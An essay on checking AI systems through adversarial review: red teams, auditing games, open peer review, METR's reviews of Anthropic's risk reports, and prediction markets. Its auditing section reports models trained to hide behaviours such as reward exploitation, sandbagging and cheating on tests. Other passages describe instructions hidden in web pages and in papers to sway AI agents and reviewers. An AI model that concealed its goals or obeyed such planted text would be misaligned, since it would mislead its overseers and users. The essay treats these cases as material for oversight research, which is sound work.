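Beniers and colleagues point out that this saving shrinks when evidence can arrive at different times. If one advocate finds proof early, the other can at best restore the status quo. To keep her searching, the judge has to pay something for the status quo as well, which again rewards some idleness. Having the advocates work in turn is cheaper, because the judge can set the second one's reward after seeing what the first has found. Many European governments prepare budgets in this order, with ministries arguing for more money before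 the finance ministry looks for cuts. Working in turn causes delay, or less searching if time is short. A red team could likewise report first, and the defenders could then be paid for showing that particular findings are wrong.

A later paper, *Partisan Advocates*, lets agents' pay depend on the evidence as well as the decision, and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

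The argument depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can forge evidence. Beniers and colleagues also assume that nobody can conceal it, but they describe an earlier model by Milgrom and Roberts (1986) in which interested parties can hide information but not manipulate it. Opposing advocates are still useful in that model, since each has a reason to reveal what the other would rather hide. A judge who understands their motives can also draw conclusions from what they leave out. Forgery is far more damaging, because an advocate whose pay depends on winning has more reason to invent evidence than someone on a fixed salary.

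For AI systems, this assumption fits the attackers better than the defenders. If a red team finds a request that makes a model give dangerous help, the white team can run the request again to check. The blue team can't prove in the same way that the model is safe. It can only show that many attacks have failed. It also usually works for the company that holds the logs and training records, so it can conceal information more easily. The advocacy model also assumes that the two advocates don't make a private deal and that the judge weighs the evidence correctly.

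### Assigned opponents and real dissenters

A person assigned to argue against a proposal may have a different effect from someone who believes it is wrong. The Catholic Church introduced a devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and business schools have taught managers to use the same technique.

*Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, summarises the early experiments on both methods, on which Schwenk had published a meta-analysis in 1990. Groups with a devil's advocate performed better than groups that relied on expert advice without any conflict. So did groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which the opponent also proposes a rival plan. Fjermestad's *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019) reviewed 52 studies from fifty years of research. Devil's advocacy did best in experiments, most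 of them with students, while case studies of real organisations supported dialectical inquiry.

In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups in an experiment had to pool what each member knew to find the best option. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make those decisions harder to carry out.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, compared assigned opponents with real ones. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, participants who all favoured a low sum sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. The messages they saw from their group were scripted. In some groups everyone agreed, and in others one person argued for a high sum. Participants believed either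 that this was the person's own opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, but those who thought the dissent was sincere afterwards wrote down thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts in defence of their original position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tried to make the assigned role more convincing. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same objections in every group. In one condition she was simply a dissenter. In the others she was a devil's advocate whose own view was unknown, known to be the opposite of what she argued, or known to be the same. The plain dissenter led the others to produce more solutions, and more creative ones, but the devil's advocate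 did not, even when the group knew she believed her own arguments. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a part because they can't persuade her to change her position.

These experiments measured thoughts and ideas rather than correct decisions, so they don't show that groups with a real dissenter are right more often. Other experiments also suggest that real dissent helps, though. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Real disagreement among members did more than devil's advocacy to stop a group from looking only for information that supported its favourite option. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) reports that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing course of action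 when they had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate, so the two may work better together.

An assigned opponent therefore seems better than none but worse than a real one, and part of the reason may be that an assigned opponent is less motivated. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, notes that a devil's advocate gains little by pressing hard and often doesn't.

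A red team that attacks a system avoids some of this weakness, because it is rewarded for succeeding and a working attack is just as convincing when someone was paid to find it. Nemeth's results matter more for red teams that produce arguments, such as a critique of a company's claim that its model has no hidden aims. The panel would do better to let the alignment researcher pursue his own doubts than to announce that he is there to play the critic.

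### Searching for a planted flaw

A red team that finds nothing may have done its work badly, or there may have been nothing to find. Auditing games remove this ambiguity by planting a flaw. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and other teams look for it without knowing what it is. The organisers know what the behaviour is, so they can measure how well the other teams search.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams found the objective. It contrasts this with another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which auditors who could only send inputs and read outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. This suggests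 that deeper access helps, but the two games also used different flaws and auditors. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from skill or luck, and no team can play again once it knows the answer.

*AuditBench* makes the game repeatable by replacing the human auditors with an AI investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising everything Anthropic's researchers do. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from invented documents that described it. Many revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to conceal it. One method used only good examples of concealment, while a second, more effective method also penalised admissions. Combining the 14 behaviours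 with the two ways of teaching them and the two ways of training concealment gives 56 models.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and change its standing instructions. In most conditions it also had one extra tool. It ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any were right. Each condition had 16 runs per model.

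| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote many varied passages for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper that made the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper that supplied the first words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Records from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
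| A tool that altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't examine the model's internals. The five tools that do helped mainly with the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. For that group, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger concealment training, they were on average slightly worse than having no extra tool. For the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

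Some tools revealed useful evidence that the investigator did not follow up. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features found some for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. The honesty tool made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time on those false admissions. In two-thirds of the runs where the investigator had the plain-text tool without a helper, it never used the tool.

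Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and a better investigator would waste less, so these rates are weak evidence of what an AI auditor can find today. The ranking of the tools may also change with a better investigator. The flaws were narrow and deliberately planted, which Sheshadri and colleagues think may make them easier to find than flaws that emerge gradually in ordinary training.

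The results suggest that an audit agreement should cover more than access to a model's internals. Even the methods that worked without that access need permissions that ordinary customers often lack, such as writing the start of the model's answer or using the model without its chat format. Auditors also need to know how the developer trained the model, because a tool that works after one kind of training may be useless after another.

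### Rivals and prize hunters

A competitor has an obvious motive to look for faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations on the other's publicly available models and published the findings. Each company had expert staff and used tests that the other had not designed. A rival is also more like Nemeth's real dissenter than an employee told to criticise is.

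But a rival may exaggerate or withhold criticism out of self-interest. When two companies test each other, one that publishes a harsh report risks a harsh reply, and both lose if the public concludes that neither product is safe. They may also share blind spots, since they train similar systems in similar ways. Because the models were already on the market, the tests could not inform the decision to release them. Outside researchers have also begun to test the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models at work.

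Public contests let anyone act as the attacker. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has run them since September 2024. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes the largest, which opened in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants worked in simulated environments, where they hid instructions in material such as web pages and forum posts and tried to make an AI agent obey them while it worked on another task. The rules required a person to direct each AI agent under test, and barred anyone caught ignoring an agent that misbehaved.

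Contests reach people a company would not think to hire. The most successful attacker in the original competition was a lawyer from Melbourne. At that time, contestants broke some models within minutes and could usually break even the best-defended within about a day. Defences have since improved, and attacks on agents take more technical skill. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work.

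Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a later contest, held from 16 to 27 November 2026. The 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan hides the models' names from participants, which makes it harder for them to favour or punish a particular company.

The comparison between models is more informative than the rates themselves. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke anything, so the average mixes experts with people who never succeeded. A skilled attacker probably succeeds on far more than 0.3% of attempts and can make thousands of them. A contest also finds only the kind of failure it pays for. A prize for making a model break its rules, for example, gives nobody a reason to look for a model that breaks them without prompting.

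### How red teams fail

The target's managers may choose the attackers or edit their report. The Defense Science Board warned that a red team can be "captured" by the organisation it examines, or can compromise its own independence by trying to guess what its sponsor wants to hear. The board contrasted this with a navy programme that had looked for weaknesses in US missile submarines since the early 1970s. That team had stable funding and detailed access, and it reported to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order changes. An AI company could imitate this by having its red team report to the board of directors instead of the head of the product, though that does not help if the directors also want a quick release. A related problem arises when outside testers are paid by the companies they test, even if the payment is a prize.

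The rules of an exercise can also exclude the real weakness. The US military presented Millennium Challenge 2002, a large war game, as an experiment that would give the opposing force some freedom to act. That force's commander complained about how the game was run, and the Defense Science Board concluded that the organisers had arranged events in a way that prevented free play, which made it more a demonstration than an experiment. Such omissions can also be accidental. The board noted that Japanese planners before Pearl Harbor concentrated on American battleships and never considered how much aircraft carriers would matter. In *AuditBench*, the Petri records were of limited use partly because Petri's standard scenarios mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage, while many of the planted behaviours were much more ordinary.

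An AI developer can exclude a weakness from the exercise without meaning to. It may offer a version of the model without the tools that customers will connect to it, or allow a week for an attack that takes a month. The red team should be able to object to the rules in writing, and when the white team reports the result, it should also list what the exercise did not cover.

The two teams can also tacitly agree to go easy on each other. Colleagues who will work together next year have reason to spare each other embarrassment, so the red team might leave a known weak point alone and the blue team might praise the red team's thoroughness in return. Money can also encourage collusion. In the earlier example of paid advocates, each advocate's expected bonus only just covered her costs. If the two secretly agree that only one will search and that they will share any bonus, their expected joint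 profit is 0.3 × £47,619 − £10,000, or about £4,300. The judge then hears evidence from only one side and assumes that the other searched and found nothing.

Keeping the teams apart would make a truce harder, but the Defense Science Board also wanted them to interact closely, because a red team that doesn't understand the system becomes "just another sideline critic". The white team could instead plant a few flaws, as in an auditing game, and see how many the red team reports. This would catch laziness as well as collusion. It works only if the teams can't tell the planted flaws from real ones. Even then, a red team might report every planted flaw and keep quiet about a real one that embarrassed its friends.

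The last failure is that nobody has to act on the findings. For more than ten years, a US missile defence programme asked small groups of young engineers, without access to secret information, to invent ways to defeat the system. They built several devices that worked in flight tests, but the Defense Science Board could not tell whether the programme had much effect on missile defence. The air force had a better standard. It counted its red team as successful when the team's data changed a development plan or a purchase. Support can also disappear. A former member of US Central Command's red team recalls in War on the Rocks that many commands had such teams in 2012 and 2013, after the planning failures of the Iraq war, and that the military later stopped investing in them.

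Before the attack begins, the white team could decide how different findings would affect the release. Some would block it until the developer fixed the fault and the red team failed to reproduce it. Others would require someone with the authority to delay the launch to respond in writing by a fixed date. The Defense Science Board also wanted red teams to keep their findings confidential, because decision-makers lose confidence in a team that leaks. But confidential findings are easier to ignore, since outsiders don't know there was anything to fix.

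## Publishing the reviews: open peer review

Scientific journals have experimented with publishing the kind of criticism that red teams usually deliver in confidence. In ordinary peer review, a few specialists advise an editor, confidentially and usually anonymously, on whether to publish a paper. Open peer review removes some of that secrecy.

### Four kinds of openness

Journals use the word "open" for several practices, and each suits a different kind of distrust.

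Naming reviewers lets authors who suspect a reviewer's motives check whether a harsh report came from a rival. The medical journal BMJ adopted this practice early. Under its rules, described in *Is open peer review the fairest system?* (2011) from the European Association of Science Editors, reviewers sign their reports, declare competing interests and send the editors no secret comments. Karim Khan, who argued against the policy, feared that reviewers would hold back. Junior researchers are probably the most likely to do so, since they may one day need a job from the person they are criticising.

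Publishing the reports lets readers who distrust the editor see whether the journal overrode a serious objection and whether the reviewers did more than skim the paper. Reviewers can stay anonymous, so they should be more candid than if they signed their reports. But a reviewer who knows her report will be published may leave out a half-formed suspicion that she would have mentioned to an editor in private.

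Public comment is for people who think the editor picked the wrong reviewers. It gives people little reason to be less candid, because nobody has to take part, but few people do take part for the same reason. When Nature tried it in 2006, authors agreed to post only 71 of 1,369 papers for comment. Of those 71, 33 received no comments, and eight received more than half of all the comments.

Publication before review takes power away from gatekeepers, because a hostile reviewer can't delay or bury a paper that is already online. Reviewers can still be blunt, but mistakes circulate before anyone has checked the paper. In AI, the harm from this depends on what the developer publishes early, because it can correct a risk report after the reviews arrive but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

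### What signing and publishing do to reviews

Susan van Rooyen and colleagues ran two randomised trials at the BMJ. In the first, *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations* (1999), they chose at random which reviewers would be named to the authors. Two editors and the manuscript's corresponding author then scored each review on a five-point scale, without knowing which group the reviewer was in.

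BMJ reviewers were already signing their reports by the time of the second trial, which tested whether wider publication made a further difference. In *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted*, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) randomly assigned papers to have their signed reviews posted on the journal's website or shown only to the authors. The trial involved 471 reviewers.

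In 2000, Elizabeth Walsh and colleagues published a similar trial of signing, run at the British Journal of Psychiatry. They first asked reviewers whether they would be willing to sign. For those who agreed, they randomly assigned 408 manuscripts to signed or unsigned review.

The largest study, by Giangiacomo Bravo and colleagues in 2019, examined a pilot in which five Elsevier journals published their reviewers' reports. The study covered 9,220 submissions and 18,525 reviews from 2010 to 2017. The pilot was not a randomised trial, so other changes over those years could have affected the results.

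| Study | What became open | Quality and tone | Willingness to review | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ, 1999 | Reviewer's name, to the authors | 3.09 out of 5 for named reviewers, 3.06 for anonymous ones | 35% of those asked to be named declined, against 23% of the others | No significant difference |
| British Journal of Psychiatry, 2000 | Reviewer's name, to the authors | Signed reviews were better and more courteous | 76% agreed to sign | Signed reviews took longer |
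| BMJ, 2010 | Signed reports, to everyone | No important difference in quality | High refusal rate, but no comparison group | About 25 minutes longer |
| Elsevier pilot, 2019 | Reports, to everyone | Younger and non-academic reviewers became more positive and objective | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Refusal rates in the second BMJ trial can't be compared between the two groups. According to ASAPbio, which promotes open publishing in biology, the researchers invited reviewers without telling them which group a paper was in, and dropped the paper if all four candidates declined. People who strongly objected to having their reviews published probably never entered the trial, so it could not measure how publication would have affected their reviews.

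Trish Groves, a deputy editor at the BMJ, defended the journal's policy in *Is open peer review the fairest system?*. She reported that only a handful of reviewers a year gave open review as their reason for declining. This fits with the higher refusal rate in the 1999 trial, since people can decline without giving their real reason. Reviewers may also have become used to signing. But in the Elsevier pilot, where signing was optional, only 8.1% of reviewers revealed their names.

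None of these studies found that openness made reviews worse on average. But a quality score measures only what a reviewer wrote, not the suspicions she left out, so the studies are weaker evidence about candour than they seem. In Walsh's trial, reviewers who signed were more likely to recommend publication, which suggests one way that candour might suffer. In a review of an AI system, the same leniency would raise the risk of false approval.

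Most journals that have opened their reviews publish the reports and let reviewers choose whether to sign. Since June 2025, Nature has automatically published the reports and the authors' replies alongside the new research papers it accepts. ICLR, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, posts anonymous reviews of both accepted and rejected papers and lets the public comment. NeurIPS, another of the largest, publishes the reviews of accepted papers and lets rejected authors choose whether to make theirs public.

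The biology journal eLife went further in 2023, when it stopped accepting or rejecting papers after review. It now publishes every paper its editors send to reviewers, along with the reviewers' reports and a short assessment that grades the evidence on a fixed scale from "inadequate" to "exceptional". Readers learn more from these than from a yes or no. But eLife lost its impact factor, a widely used measure of prestige, because the company that calculates it objected to a journal publishing work that its own reviewers found inadequate. A release panel could borrow the graded assessment, but someone would still have to decide whether to release the model.

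### Two committees and the same papers

Published reviews often disagree, and readers may take this as a sign of bias. Two NeurIPS experiments suggest how much disagreement to expect from reviewers who are probably honest.

In 2014 the conference's organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. Each committee accepted about 22.5% of its papers. Had both drawn lots at that rate, they would have disagreed on

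2 × 0.225 × (1 − 0.225) ≈ 35%

of the papers. They actually disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. That is better than a lottery, but not by a wide margin. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about 57%; with lots, the figure would have been 77.5%.

The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, after submissions had grown more than fivefold. The committees disagreed on 23% of them. If the conference had rerun its review, about half of the list of accepted papers would have been different, much as in 2014. Growth had therefore not made the decisions noticeably more arbitrary. The organisers also calculated that accepting fewer papers would make decisions more arbitrary.

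Cortes and Lawrence later checked how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. The reviewers' scores predicted citations for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, but not for accepted papers. The committees were apparently better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones, though citations are a poor measure of quality, so this is only modest evidence. If AI evaluators resemble conference reviewers, they may agree about a plainly dangerous model but disagree about one near the threshold, where a company most needs their advice.

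Publishing the reports lets readers see that one reviewer gave a paper 3 and another gave it 8. Readers still can't tell what a different set of reviewers would have decided, because almost every paper gets only one set. Publishing also doesn't make the reviewers agree, and for that an organiser needs more reviewers, clearer criteria or a better rule for combining scores. Letting reviewers discuss a case may only hide the problem. In a 2017 study of simulated panels for research grants, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues found that discussion brought the members of each panel closer together but did not bring the panels closer to each other.

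A dishonest company can also exploit this noise by consulting several panels and publishing only the favorable reviews. If each independent panel has a 30% chance of approving a borderline model, a company that consults three panels has a 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% chance of getting at least one approval. Publication protects readers only if the company commits, before it knows the results, to publishing every review.

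### Cheating and retaliation

In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described rings of researchers who secretly traded favourable reviews at conferences. Large conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review, so members of a ring tell each other the titles of their papers, bid for each other's papers and give them high scores. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers doesn't prevent this, because the members already know who wrote the papers.

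Organisers can make a ring's bids less likely to succeed. Steven Jecmen and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a conference should limit the probability of any reviewer getting a particular paper. A program finds the probabilities that best match papers to expertise within those limits, then uses them to assign reviewers at random. In their tests, a limit of 50% preserved more than 90% of the best achievable match quality. The method reduces the benefit of collusion but doesn't end it, because a ring can respond by recruiting more members.

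Publishing the reviewers' names would help outsiders spot two people who always praise each other, but it would also let rejected authors see whom to blame. Conferences usually compromise by publishing the reports without names and letting the organisers keep the list of who wrote them, so everyone has to trust whoever stores it.

On 27 November 2025 that arrangement failed at OpenReview, the platform that ICLR and many other conferences use. A software fault let anyone look up the names of authors, reviewers and the senior reviewers who make recommendations on papers. ICLR was in the middle of its discussion period, with the reviews already public, so an author could match a name to a hostile report. The organisers threatened to reject the papers of anyone who exploited the leak. They restored the scores that papers had before the discussion and gave each paper a new senior reviewer. This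 limited the effect of any pressure on reviewers, but it also discarded score changes reviewers had made for good reasons. These measures could not restore the anonymity of reviewers who had relied on it to write frankly.

Reviewers' use of AI is another problem. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined about 75,800 reviews for the same conference and classified 21% as entirely AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, so the exact share is uncertain. If two reviewers paste a paper into the same model, the editor gets roughly the same opinion from both. Some authors have also hidden instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to be favourable.

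In 2026 the conference ICML used the same trick to catch reviewers, hiding instructions in the papers it sent out so that reviews written by an AI would contain telltale phrases. It then rejected 497 papers from people who had agreed to review without AI but used it. AI can also help human reviewers. In a randomised experiment at ICLR in 2025, an AI system privately sent reviewers suggestions about vague or mistaken comments, and 27% of those who received suggestions revised their reviews.

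AI companies have begun using AI to review their own work. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), Claude, the company's own model, reviews the assessment of whether Anthropic's models are misaligned. Claude may notice real errors, but a reader who distrusts Anthropic has little reason to treat the review as independent.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are probably the nearest thing to published peer review in AI oversight. METR's *Updates* list one from October 2025 and four from 2026. The reviewer is named and the reviews are public, but Anthropic has the right to redact parts of them, which scientific journals would not normally let an author do.

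The first review of 2026, in March, concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report, which included five passages missing from the public version. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly. METR also discussed the redactions, so readers had an outside opinion on passages they could not see.

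In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) was much more critical of Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 or weaker models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. According to METR, the survey covered only 16 people, so that answer was about 6% of the sample. METR also objected to the survey's wording and coarse questions. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone.

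This is a good example of what a published review can do. METR separated Anthropic's conclusion from the argument for it, while a simple vote to approve would have combined them. It also published two reviews, one of the original report and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended the original to readers, so Anthropic could fix the mistakes without erasing the record of them.

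The October review, which covered the August report's section on misalignment, was the one Anthropic could have vetoed, so readers might not have learned of a negative verdict. Jurkovic and colleagues described the review as relatively lightweight and expected better terms in future.

METR's review of 5 November covered the August report's section on automated research. In the public version, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR was less reassuring and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

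*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public wording with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

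The public sentence was therefore defensible as a summary of the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Readers of the public report had no way to learn this until METR's review revealed it nearly three months later.

METR published the review alongside a broader assessment of Anthropic's progress, for which it had access from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes training metrics, test scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and interviews with staff. Brinsa adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic decided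 which confidential details to remove.

Readers can check only part of the result. Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The published analysis, which uses a score combining many benchmarks, puts the speedup at about 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about as well. An outsider with only this analysis could reasonably believe that progress has barely accelerated or that its pace has almost tripled. METR's greater confidence comes from evidence that Anthropic removed from the published version.

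The "twice as fast" in METR's assessment also measures something different from the "factor of 2" in the August report. METR compared the company's progress with its past progress, whereas Anthropic compared its research with what it could have done without AI. METR's staff attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI, so the speed-up from AI is 2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7, which is below two. METR's headline finding therefore doesn't refute Anthropic's sentence, and any case that the sentence understated the acceleration rests mainly on the private report. Readers can compare the quoted wording, but they have to trust METR about the rest of that report.

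These distinctions get lost quickly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but omitted the limit to well-specified tasks in its summary.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended them because the redacted details could help other companies move faster. That may well be true, and it would be both a safety and a commercial reason for the redactions. But Anthropic, which benefits from the secrecy, also decided how much was necessary. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are. According to Brinsa, it also warned readers that they had to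 rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, called on evaluators to publish their evidence. She concedes that complete openness is impractical. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it published an account of its methods but withheld its prompts and code.

Someone other than the company could also read the redacted material in confidence. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic declined to give a British parliamentary committee the unredacted assessment. The committee's chair replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The committee could use that copy to check whether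 METR's conclusions followed from the evidence and whether Anthropic had removed more than it needed to. It would need technical advisers to do this well, and the public would have to trust its account of the material.

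## Paying for accurate forecasts: prediction markets

METR's staff have seen evidence about Anthropic's progress that the public has not, so readers mostly have to trust what METR says about it. Well-informed people can also share what they know by betting on future events in a prediction market. Anyone can read their combined opinion from the price without seeing the evidence or trusting any particular trader. Everyone still has to trust whoever decides how the bets turned out.

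### Why a price can serve as a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if independent testers get a new model to help with a named dangerous task before the end of next year, and nothing if they don't. A trader who puts the chance at 70% expects the contract to pay 70 cents on average, so she expects to profit by buying below that price or selling above it. Her trades pull the price towards her estimate. When nobody wants to trade further, a price of 60 cents means roughly that the traders jointly put the chance at 60%.

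The market price only roughly matches what traders believe, because rich traders move it more than poor ones and cautious traders stop trading before it reaches their own estimate. The match is worst for the gravest risks. A bet on human extinction would never pay anyone, so its price would stay near zero whatever traders believed.

A bet also needs someone to take the other side. The statistician on the panel of five would be unwise to accept a bet from the tester, who has spent three weeks with the model and probably expects to win. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) describes the general problem. If everyone is rational and trades only for profit, they take each offer as a sign that the other side knows more, so nobody trades. A sponsor can make trading possible by offering to trade with anyone and accepting a limited loss.

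### Hanson's market maker

The economist Robin Hanson designed a program that does this automatically, the logarithmic market scoring rule. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) starts from an older way of paying a single forecaster. If she gives probability r to the outcome that occurs, she receives a fixed sum plus b ln(r), where the sponsor chooses b. She expects to earn the most by reporting exactly what she believes. Hanson's rule also lets anyone replace the current forecast. The newcomer pays the previous forecaster's score and collects her own.

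The same rule works as a market in contracts. Let q_i be the number of contracts on outcome i that traders hold. The program keeps track of

C(q) = b ln(Σ exp(q_i / b)),

and a trader who changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The current price of a contract on outcome i is

p_i = exp(q_i / b) / Σ exp(q_j / b),

so the prices always add up to 1. With n outcomes and equal starting prices, the sponsor can lose at most b ln n.

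Take a yes-or-no question with b = 100, on which nobody has traded yet. Each contract costs 50 cents, and C is 100 ln 2, or 69.3. The alignment researcher believes that the chance of a yes is 70%. To raise the price to 0.70 he needs exp(q/100) = 0.7/0.3, so he buys 100 ln(7/3), or about 84.7 contracts. They cost him

100 ln(7/3 + 1) − 100 ln 2 ≈ 120.4 − 69.3 = $51.1,

which is about 60 cents each, because the price rises as he buys. If the event happens, he collects $84.7 and gains $33.6. If it doesn't, he loses the $51.1. By his own estimate he can expect to gain 0.7 × 33.6 − 0.3 × 51.1, or about $8.2.

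His expected gain would fall to $5.4 if he exaggerated and pushed the price to 0.80, and to $6.1 if he stopped at 0.60. But this reasoning holds only for someone who trades once. Chen and Pennock point out that a trader who can come back later may bluff by first pushing the price the wrong way and then profiting from the people who followed.

The sponsor's total payment does not grow with the number of traders, because each new trader covers the payment owed to the previous one. If the statistician moves the price back to 0.50, the sponsor owes nothing overall. The sponsor pays at most $69.3, which happens if traders move the price of the correct answer to 1.

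Choosing b is harder. If b is too small, a few contracts move the price sharply, and if it is too large, even a well-informed trader can barely move it. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* suggests treating b as the price the sponsor pays for information and setting it higher for more important questions. Everyone else can read the forecast for free, which is a reason for a government or a charity to sponsor markets on AI risk.

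### Betting on other people's research

Markets on whether published findings will replicate are a useful test of this approach, because researchers often doubt each other's work and repeating the experiment eventually provides an answer. Anna Dreber and colleagues ran the best-known early example in 2015. They gave psychologists money to bet on whether findings would hold up when other teams tested them again. A price above 50 cents counted as a forecast of success. Market prices correctly predicted the results for 29 of 41 findings (71%), while a survey of the same people before trading correctly predicted 58%.

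The advantage shrank as more results came in. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* reports that, across four such projects, the markets were correct on 76 of 104 findings (73%) and the surveys on 68 of 103 (66%). With about a hundred findings, some of that gap may be due to chance. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) analysed the pooled data in *Predicting replicability* and concluded that both methods capture real knowledge about which findings will hold up. Traders can also be too optimistic as a group. In markets on 28 classic findings in social psychology and decision-making, prices implied that 70% would replicate, but only 57% did.

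Market prices and survey answers mostly contain the same information. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, their correlation across 41 studies was 0.90. A much larger research programme compared a market with structured group judgement, and the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* describes both as reasonably accurate.

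So if evaluators are honest, a sponsor could save a good deal of trouble by just asking them. A market's main advantage over a survey should be that lying costs money, but these experiments hardly tested that, because few of the researchers had much to gain from a false answer. The consultant on the panel has more to gain from one, because she needs her contract renewed.

### Pushing the price

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to push down the price of a contract on harm. Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested this kind of manipulation in 2006. Traders in a laboratory market had different clues about what an asset was worth, and the experimenters paid half of them extra if the asset traded at higher prices. The bribes did not make the final prices less accurate, because the other traders expected inflated offers and adjusted the prices they would accept.

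*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a theoretical model in which manipulation can even make prices more accurate. Informed traders profit at the manipulator's expense, which gives traders more reason to become informed. This assumes that they can find the relevant evidence. If the developer holds most of it, outsiders may not know that the price is wrong.

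Porter later coauthored *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), which reports an experiment with the opposite result. Manipulators made prices useless, and inexperienced observers who relied on those prices tended to make wrong forecasts.

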